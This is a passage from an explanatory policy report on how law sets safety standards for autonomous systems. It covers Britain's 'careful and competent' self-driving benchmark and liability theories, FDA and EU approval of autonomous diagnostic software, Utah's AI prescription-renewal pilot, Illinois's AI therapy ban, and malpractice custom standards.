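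The Law Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers because they considered the public's acceptance of risk a political question. But they insisted that the standard be measurable and that self-driving cars be compared with drivers in Great Britain. Some American states have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths, so a car that is safer than drivers in Phoenix may not be safer than drivers in Leeds.

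### What the government's consultations found

The previous government proposed the "competent and careful" benchmark, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed. Some opponents thought it too low, and others doubted that automated cars could meet it or that it would reduce collisions. Many respondents asked what "competent and careful" meant.

The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, but produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Most respondents who tried to describe it listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying the law and braking smoothly. A few said that no definition was possible, since the case law on careless and dangerous driving contains no absolute standard either. Members of the public at six government workshops also found the phrase ambiguous, but they accepted it more readily once they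 understood that it meant better than average.

The Act allowed ministers to demand more than careful and competent driving, but they chose that minimum. The Department for Transport gave four main reasons. First, nobody had defined a higher standard in a way that officials could measure. Second, people associated largely the same behaviours with a higher standard as with careful and competent driving. Third, the UN regulations on automated driving systems also use careful and competent driving, so a higher British standard might add requirements that makers face nowhere else. Fourth, extra requirements would delay authorisation, and so delay safer cars that could save lives.

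The argument about measurement is the weakest of these, because nobody has defined careful and competent driving in a measurable way either. The argument about delay is stronger, provided the cars are safer than the people they replace. The department's evidence that they are safer is mainly Waymo's American crash record, and it acknowledges that these results concern one company and may not carry over to Britain. The London Assembly Transport Committee remained unconvinced that Waymo's results would hold on London's more complicated streets.

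But ministers also had survey evidence from the consultancy DG Cities that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support for automated cars. A stricter standard could therefore speed up adoption even if it slowed approval, though a survey can't show how people will behave once the cars arrive.

### Turning the standard into a driving test

The draft statement has ten principles. A self-driving car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, respond to hazards before they become dangerous, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It should improve safety for everyone without shifting disproportionate risk onto any group, and interact safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services. It should drive itself only within its design limits, and its design should suit the territory where it will operate.

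Most of these principles could equally be advice to a learner driver. The last is more specific and restricts the evidence companies may use to compare a car with human drivers. Those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. This excludes the drunk drivers who make the average so easy to beat, and it is the closest the draft comes to defining a careful and competent driver.

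Officials are using tests to define the rest of the standard. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to automated cars. They intend to use the framework first for commercial pilot schemes and expect it to help with authorisation later. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems. That method would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

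By Kaplow's criterion, the British standard is becoming more like a rule. A company will be able to learn much of what it requires before putting a car on the road, whereas motorists have had to learn from prosecutions. Officials can also revise an assessment framework without waiting for a suitable case to reach court. Parliament has made the principles easier to change than to adopt, since the original statement needs a vote in both Houses but a revision takes effect after 40 days unless one of them objects.

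The weakest step in the department's reasoning is its assumption that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated cars as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. A driving test works for people partly because human abilities are correlated, so someone who can cope with a busy roundabout can almost certainly recognise a fire engine as well. A machine might handle every roundabout perfectly but fail at something no examiner would think of testing in a person, as Waymo's cars did when they treated themselves as blocking the school bus.

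A numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would avoid that assumption by measuring the outcome directly. The department rejected one because British pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years, local collision records are not always reliable, and nobody can know a car's crash rate when it is authorised. The Law Commissions had also expected a standard to be hard to measure before deployment, but they wanted a measurable one afterwards. The draft sets no numbers for either stage. The transport secretary will have to report every year on whether the cars are meeting the Act's two aims, without a fixed figure to compare them with.

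### Judging machines like people, and then people like machines

Authorisation decides whether a car may drive. A court deciding who pays for a crash faces a similar question about how careful the machine should have been. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) points out that under American law a person who injures someone is usually liable only for negligence, while the maker of a defective product is strictly liable. When software takes over a person's job, the same accident can therefore cost whoever is responsible more. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from automating even where automation would prevent accidents.

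Abbott would let the supplier of an autonomous machine avoid strict liability by showing that the machine is safer on average than a reasonable person. A court would then ask whether the machine's act was negligent, as it would with a human driver, and would not examine how the supplier had designed the machine. If the act was negligent, the supplier would still pay. Strict liability could return if the supplier's evidence turned out to be wrong. In one of Abbott's examples, it should return because a carmaker predicted one death every 200 million miles and the injured person shows that the true figure is one every 50 million.

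The obvious drawback is that people whom the machine injures without negligence would receive nothing. Abbott accepts that consumers would find it harder to recover damages, but replies that most would rather avoid an accident than be compensated for it. That is probably true of consumers as a group, but it doesn't help those who are still injured. Britain has avoided this trade-off for cars. Under a 2018 act, if an authorised car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim without requiring proof that anyone was careless, and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

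A more serious objection is that a much safer machine doesn't need the concession. Suppose that human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles and are negligent in 2 of them. A driverless fleet that has 1.5 crashes and pays for them all still pays for fewer than the human drivers do. Only a fleet with between 2 and 3 crashes per million miles would be both safer than people and worse off under strict liability. Abbott's proposal would therefore do most for the machines that improve safety least. (American courts also weigh risks against costs in many claims about defective designs, so the gap between strict liability and negligence is often narrower than it looks.)

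Once machines are safer than people and it is practical to use one instead, Abbott would judge human defendants by what a machine would have done. A motorist who hit the van in the example above could not defend a 1.6-second reaction time as normal for a human if an ordinary automated car would have braked in 0.35 seconds. People could still drive, but at their own financial risk.

Holding someone to a standard that no amount of effort could meet seems unfair, but Abbott answers that negligence law has done this since at least *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which an English court refused to lower the standard for a defendant of below-average intelligence. The precedent only partly supports him, because most people could meet the standard in that case and nobody could meet this one. Such a rule would encourage people to stop driving rather than to drive more carefully, and that is reasonable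 only where they have an affordable alternative, such as the driverless taxis that are available in Phoenix but not to a farmer in the Scottish Highlands.

### Whose care should a court examine?

Another drawback of treating the machine as a person is that it has no intentions and doesn't fear being sued. Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law depends on what someone knew or meant, so a company could escape it by delegating the act to software, which has no knowledge or intentions. They propose holding the people and companies that design and deploy AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind. A company also shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A taxi firm is liable for its drivers' carelessness,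 so it should owe passengers and pedestrians no less care after it replaces the drivers with software.

This approach makes clear who is responsible when one company runs the whole service, as Waymo does. It works less well when one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, because each can argue that another firm was responsible for taking reasonable care. Comparison with the replaced human also sets only a minimum standard, and it is impossible when software does something no person ever did, such as coordinating thousands of cars at once.

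Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software liability, doubts that courts can tell careful software development from careless. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), he argues that failures are statistically inevitable in complex software and that no practical amount of testing can rule them out. A bug is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. Developers also have no agreed set of practices for courts to judge them by. Choi expects that imposing damages for failing to prevent every error would slow the rollout of useful machines without improving the software.

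Choi's alternative draws on car crash law from the late 1960s, when American courts began to hold carmakers liable for designs that made injuries worse, even if the design had not caused the collision. Choi would likewise ask whether a developer had built in adequate ways to limit the damage when software fails. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, for example, a court could leave open whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting the woman and focus on why it then pulled over with her underneath.

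But software can limit the damage from a failure only if the failure is detected. Waymo's cars passed school buses without detecting a fault, so no emergency procedure would have started. A safe response can also be hard to define, since a car that stops whenever it is uncertain may block an ambulance.

Abbott's approach avoids part of Choi's problem because a court would compare what the machine did with what a good driver would have done, without evaluating the code. The British principles do the same. But a judgment about the car's behaviour gives its engineers little guidance about which precautions would have been enough.

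### The ratchet

Any standard based on human drivers becomes easier to meet as machines improve. Suppose careful and competent drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles. A company whose cars have 1.9 would meet the standard even if a rival's cars had only 0.4. The law would treat the company's cars as careful, even though people could still be hurt in crashes that the rival's cars would have avoided.

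Abbott expects courts to eventually start judging machines against other machines. The standard would then rise whenever someone released a better machine, and it would never fall. This would put constant pressure on weaker companies, but a competitor's release could make a car substandard overnight, and a software update couldn't fix that if the improvement needed a new sensor. A company with many older cars on the road might even hold back a safer model because it would make the rest of its fleet look negligent, much as the single large firm in Kotowski and colleagues' model holds back on compliance.

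It would also be hard to know which machine was best. If one fleet has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles and another has 0.5, each would have to drive about 350 million miles for a 50% chance of a statistically significant difference. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, driving that far would take about two years, far longer than either fleet would keep the same software. A court could more easily compare how two machines handle one situation, such as the van at the side road, though the machine that does better there may do worse elsewhere.

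A compromise is to raise a human benchmark on a schedule. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart saw some attraction in requiring a percentage improvement every five years for two decades. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested to them that automated cars might start at 5 percent safer than human drivers and improve by another 5 percent every other year. Such a schedule is a prescriptive rule about how fast the standard rises, so companies could plan for it. But whoever sets it has to guess how fast the technology will improve. Reimer's schedule would require cars to be 55 percent safer than human drivers after 20 years, while in 2025 Waymo was already reporting reductions of more than 80 percent in several kinds of injury crash.

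Several respondents to the 2025 call for evidence wanted regular reassessment instead, and the UK Parliament has allowed for it. Ministers may use the 40-day procedure to raise the benchmark above careful and competent driving, once they can see what the cars can do. The Act doesn't require them to, and companies whose cars only just pass would have good reason to lobby against a higher benchmark.

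## How do prescriptive medical rules treat software that acts without a doctor?

Two bodies of law can apply to medical software that acts without a doctor. One governs medical products and keeps them off the market until they meet set requirements. The other reserves acts such as diagnosing illness and prescribing drugs to people who hold a licence. In the United States the federal government regulates the products and the states license the people, so software can satisfy one body of law and still break the other.

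### A device that is supposed to stay the same

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated use, based on evidence about a particular version. A company that wants to change the device significantly generally has to apply again, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works for an artificial hip but suits software less well, because a company can keep improving software by training it on data from more patients.

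IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic system to get through this process. The FDA authorised it on 11 April 2018, about three months after the company applied. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose their sight each year. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and within minutes the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. No specialist has to review the result (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, so a test during a routine visit could reach many who would otherwise go without.

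*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial on which the FDA relied. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The company locked the software before the trial began. Ten primary care clinics then enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the software. Expert photographers separately took wider images and retinal scans, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers could compare the software's result with the centre's grading for 819 people.

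| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the software flagged) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the software cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, including everyone with the most advanced form. It also flagged 65 of the 621 people who didn't have more than mild disease, and they would have gone to an eye doctor unnecessarily. The sensitivity result is less certain than it looks because its confidence interval extends below the target. Another 40 people had no grading from Wisconsin, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

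Matching human specialists is not a demanding standard here. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases on the same grading scale. But an ophthalmologist also looks for other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. The FDA authorised the software for a single diagnostic task, so its result is no substitute for a complete eye examination.

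The authorisation required no new statute. It also set written requirements, such as clinical testing and user training, for later systems of the same type, including those made by rival companies. One competitor, EyeArt, obtained clearance in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three pivotal studies of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

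IDx-DR also avoided conflict with the laws that reserve medical acts to doctors. A health care provider orders the test, and a positive result leads to a referral to an eye doctor, who still makes the diagnosis that leads to treatment.

### Approving changes in advance

The makers of IDx-DR later developed a version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new study of this version at eight clinics between March and November 2023, designed with the FDA's input. A new study is probably justified when a new camera covers less of the retina, but a full application is harder to justify every time a company retrains the same software on more photographs.

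The FDA lets a company get approval for future changes to a device along with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency accepted an early one in February 2020, for software that guides a nurse through an ultrasound of the heart. Congress expressly authorized such plans in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, finds little difference between the draft and the 2024 text, except that the title now covers AI generally and not just machine learning.

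The plan works in four steps:

1. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, the method it will use to develop, test and release them, and their likely effects on safety. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes these three parts.
2. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. If it agrees, it authorises the listed changes along with the device (Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) calls them "pre-authorized").
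3. The maker carries out a change, runs the tests it promised, and releases the new version if it passes. It doesn't have to submit a new application for each change, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.
4. For a significant change outside the plan, the maker goes back to the ordinary process.

Suppose a company plans to retrain its eye-screening software twice a year. It promises to test each version on 2,000 photographs the engineers have never used, and to release it only if sensitivity is at least 87 percent and specificity at least 90 percent. A version that scores 89 and 91 can go straight to clinics, but one that scores 95 and 88 can't, even if most doctors would prefer it. If the company wants the software to detect glaucoma as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

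Such a plan is a prescriptive rule that the company drafts and the regulator approves, much like an accepted safety case. Unlike Zoox's operational authorization, which NHTSA can rewrite, it lets the company make changes without waiting for officials, but only changes the company foresaw. A company can easily foresee retraining on new data, but not replacing the whole model with a better design invented next year.

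### Europe's risk classes and the normal chest X-ray

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a bad decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. From class IIa upwards, an independent body has to assess the product before it is sold. The classes don't depend on whether a doctor checks the output, so software that replaces a radiologist can be in the same class as software that assists one.

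ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its class IIb certificate in 2022. It reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal, and leaves the rest to people. Even a numbered list of risk classes leaves room for judgement. ChestLink was placed in class IIb, but a missed tumour can be fatal, which would suggest class III.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It did not issue a normal report for 1,090 of the 1,100 patients with abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72 percent, though radiologists writing for colleagues may leave out minor or familiar findings.

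ChestLink achieved this by passing most of the X-rays to a person. It would have reported only 130 of the 1,529 itself, and 10 of those were abnormal. The software missed under 1 percent of the abnormal X-rays, but about one in thirteen of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. That proportion would be much lower in a clinic where most patients are healthy. Anyone judging an autonomous system needs both figures, and a regulator who sets a target only for sensitivity will not see how often the "normal" reports are wrong.

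The certificate allows Oxipit to sell the software, but it does not settle whether a hospital may send out a report that no doctor has read. Under EU radiation law, evaluating the result of an X-ray is one of a practitioner's responsibilities, and each country decides who may act as a practitioner. A company can therefore have EU-wide approval for a fully autonomous product and still have to check in each country whether anyone may use it autonomously.

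The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, will add duties for medical devices that need an independent assessment, including duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2027, but in 2026 EU lawmakers backed a delay to August 2028, when ChestLink will have had its certificate for about six years. The duties could change again before they apply, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Act has its own version of the change control plan, under which a change that the maker specified at the first assessment does not require another assessment.

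### Prescription renewals in Utah

The laws on reserved acts are harder to avoid with prescribing software than with an eye test, because a pharmacist needs an order from someone legally authorized to give one. Utah has responded by suspending the rules for selected companies. A 2024 statute created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to waive legal requirements temporarily, so the state can test a product before deciding whether to change the law.

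In January 2026, software from Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The state licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals. The form must still name a doctor as the prescriber, even when the software made the decision, and the division agreed not to discipline doctors for being named. Injured patients keep whatever right to sue they had before.

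Most of the conditions are prescriptive rules. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It works from a fixed list of drugs that includes antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the total at 191. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

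The agreement reduces human review in three phases. The last column of the table shows how little a clean record would prove, calculated on the assumption of one renewal per patient.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor | Serious error rate that a clean record could still hide (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both phases |
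| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

If one renewal in 200 caused serious harm, the first phase would have a 29 percent chance of finding no such cases. The second phase would almost certainly find the problem, but only after patients had received their drugs. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in the second phase, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 percent sample.

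#### Results so far

The state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, then, doctors would have agreed with about 66 renewals and wanted more information about 6. They would have considered about 9 of the 28 referrals overly cautious.

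A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed a drug and neither doctor found the renewal appropriate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, adds that the risk in disputed cases ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence yet of any benefit.

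These are encouraging results for an early trial, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The state has since ordered an independent evaluation. The trial was still in its first phase in August, seven months after launch, so up to then the software had worked only under complete medical supervision.

#### The doctors' objections

The state's medical licensing board learned of the program only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it interacts with anything the patient has started taking. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

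The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the trial at any time. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) took a middle position and urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

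In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, Doctronic's founders argue that the alternative to the software is patients running out of medicine while they wait for a doctor. They put American deaths from people not taking their medication at 125,000 a year, but only some of those people had trouble getting a renewal. One founder attributes about 30 percent of the problem to friction of all kinds, including cost, which online renewal does little to reduce.

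The board compares the software with a careful doctor, while Doctronic compares it with the care people actually get, much as in the disagreement over driverless cars. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If that is the usual practice, software that asks eight sets of questions may well be more thorough than the average renewal and still fall short of what a good doctor who knows the patient would do.

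In response to the board's protest, the state set up a joint working group with it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records. Slides for a later meeting with the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list stronger requirements on records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. A state can make such corrections to a trial under a revocable agreement within months, without changing a statute.

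Utah went further in October 2026, when it approved software from Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two other companies, Legion and August AI, also have pilots, and the large health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on (Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

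Utah can waive only its own laws. Federal law also restricts prescribing to licensed practitioners, and the FDA regulates software that makes medical decisions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and that they wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial therefore depends on federal regulators choosing not to enforce their rules, and a new FDA commissioner could reverse that choice.

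### The ban on AI therapy in Illinois

By contrast, Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, enacted in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent to use it to record or transcribe a session. The professional may not let AI talk with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

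Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes the state's three reasons for the law: to protect patients from unqualified AI products, children as more of them turn to chatbots, and the jobs of the state's therapists. The first two are about safety. The third would still apply if the software became better than the therapists, so a company couldn't answer it with evidence that its product works well.

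The Act is clear and took effect at once, but it bans some uses that seem harmless or helpful. It appears to forbid software that warns a therapist that a client sounds suicidal, even with the therapist in full control, because the software would be detecting a mental state. Unlike Utah's agreements, the Act gives companies no procedure for earning an exception.

Some evidence suggests that the ban keeps some people from getting treatment that would help them. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen further among the chatbot users. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot can safely replace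 a therapist. But a waiting list is the right comparison for the many people who are waiting for therapy.

### Speed and safety

Regulators have approved narrow autonomous software reasonably quickly. IDx-DR and ChestLink both reached the market under existing legislation, and the FDA began accepting change control plans almost three years before Congress wrote them into law. The rules on reserved acts have changed more slowly. Nearly eight years passed between IDx-DR's authorisation and Utah's first AI prescription renewal, and Utah still allows such renewals only under a temporary exemption. Part of the delay was technical, since software that could competently discuss a patient's medicines hardly existed in 2018.

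The eye test has the best safety evidence, including a large trial in the kind of clinic that would use it. Most medical AI reaches the American market with much less evidence, because a maker can often get clearance by showing that a product is similar to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls by late 2024. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and products without clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. Most of these devices assist a doctor, so the figures are limited evidence about autonomous ones, but they do suggest that approval protects patients less when the regulator asks for less evidence.

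Utah's evidence so far covers whether the software agrees with doctors, but not whether patients end up healthier. Illinois will produce even less evidence because its ban prevents the use that would generate it.

### Software with no stated purpose

All of these rules depend on what a product is for. In American law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and European law has a similar test. A general-purpose chatbot can answer questions about chest pain without being a device, as long as its maker doesn't promote it for diagnosis, but a company that sells software specifically to answer the same questions may need a clinical trial.

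The Illinois Act has the same gap. It exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only a clinical or professional setting. A product that calls itself an AI therapist is plainly illegal, but a general chatbot that comforts a depressed teenager may well be lawful, even if the conversation is exactly the same. The ban therefore most affects the companies most likely to have tested their product as therapy, and it may not cover much of the use by children that worried the state.

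Extending the approval rules to general models would require very large trials. IDx-DR's trial needed 198 people with the disease to measure sensitivity for one condition, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Measuring sensitivity as precisely for 500 conditions would require about 100,000 patients with those conditions, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results were in. A change control plan wouldn't help much, because a company that builds a medical product on another firm's model doesn't decide when that model changes and so can't describe the changes in advance.

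Several American doctors and officials would prefer to treat such software more like a doctor. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing framework with common standards of readiness. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. One of the long-term models on Utah's slides combines FDA evaluation, a state-monitored "digital residency", and continuing discipline by the licensing division. Licensing suits a generalist better than device approval because examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, not every disease.

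A medical licence is granted on the assumption that its holder will stay roughly the same, but a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the product's name. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep" in Utah, where a company may be able to change a tool significantly after its first approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic is expected under its agreement to keep improving its system, and one of its founders has said that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the company did so after the first phase, the state's evidence from 250 patients would be about software no longer in use.

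## What does reasonable care demand when medical software gives the answer?

Most medical software advises a doctor, who then makes the decision. If that decision harms the patient, the claim usually falls under medical malpractice, the branch of negligence law that covers doctors. Malpractice law applies a standard of care, so legislatures didn't have to amend the law before doctors began to consult AI. But courts have, unusually, mostly defined this standard by what other doctors do, rather than deciding for themselves how much care was reasonable, as they do with motorists.

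### How far custom protects a doctor

The English version of this approach comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which a doctor had given him without a relaxant drug or restraints. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether either was necessary. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

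In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a body of medical opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, which includes weighing the risks against the benefits. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. The Lords expected courts to reject the views of competent experts only rarely, and the boy's family lost.

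American courts have claimed more power over other trades. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. With working radios, the crews would have heard the storm warnings, but most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Hand still held the two tugs' owners responsible, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

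Courts have seldom found doctors negligent when they followed their profession's custom. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), described in *A new standard of care for medical liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025). A 32-year-old woman lost her sight to glaucoma after her eye doctors did not screen her for it. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court found the defendants negligent even though they had followed this custom, and stressed that the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

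If a test costs $10 (an invented figure) and one patient in 25,000 has the disease, finding one case costs $250,000, which may well be worth paying to save someone's sight. But if the test also gives a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients, 250 people need further examination for each real case. Doctors may have had a reason for their custom that a court looking at one blind patient could easily miss.

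In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Courts often follow the institute's restatements but don't have to. The new one measures a doctor against what similar providers would consider competent in a similar situation. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom informs this standard but doesn't determine it. So a jury can sometimes find that a common practice wasn't good enough.

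The restatement also gives doctors a weak safe harbour. Evidence that a doctor followed an authoritative practice guideline is enough to support a finding of reasonable care, though a jury may still disagree. A patient can't use the guideline to prove that a doctor who departed from it was negligent. So a guideline that recommended a piece of software would help doctors who used it defend their care, but wouldn't prove negligence by those who didn't.

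The change will take time to reach patients. About 40 percent of states already used the language of reasonable care, according to research cited by Healthcare Perspectives Blog. But as of March 2025, the blog had found no reported court opinion that examined the new restatement. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reproduces a warning to doctors that many courts will, for now, keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

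### The unusual dose

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) use a hypothetical case to show why this matters for software. A woman has ovarian cancer, and the usual dose of her chemotherapy drug is 900 milligrams every three weeks. The hospital's software reads her file and recommends 4,500 milligrams. Her doctor can follow the recommendation or give the usual dose. The table shows how a claim would probably turn out, assuming for simplicity that only the wrong dose harms her.

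| The software is | The doctor | The patient | Under a custom-based standard | Under reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Unharmed | No claim | No claim |
| Wrong | Accepts | Harmed | Doctor probably liable | Depends on how good the evidence for the software was |
| Right | Rejects | Harmed | Doctor probably not liable | Depends on whether a competent doctor would have trusted it |
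| Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No claim | No claim |

Under the custom-based standard, the doctor runs a serious legal risk only by accepting the software's advice to give an unusual dose, no matter how often the software is right. Suppose that, among 100 patients for whom the software gives this advice, the unusual dose would harm 10 and the usual dose 30. A doctor who always follows the software may face 10 strong claims, while one who always ignores it harms 30 patients but runs little risk of liability.

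*Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an Italian review, also concludes that the law protects doctors who keep to standard care, which encourages them to reject good advice. The *Bolam* test is slightly more lenient because it protects minority practices too. But there may be no body of doctors that supports a dose software has calculated for one patient.

The doctor also tends to take the blame for the software's mistakes. According to *Behind the mask*, a review of AI in eye care, the law usually treats such software as a tool under the doctor's control, and American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to its developers. A doctor who can't see how the software reached its answer may therefore have to pay damages for its errors.

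A reasonable-care standard removes the automatic penalty for departing from custom, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a doctor needs to justify giving someone five times the normal dose.

### Experiments with mock jurors

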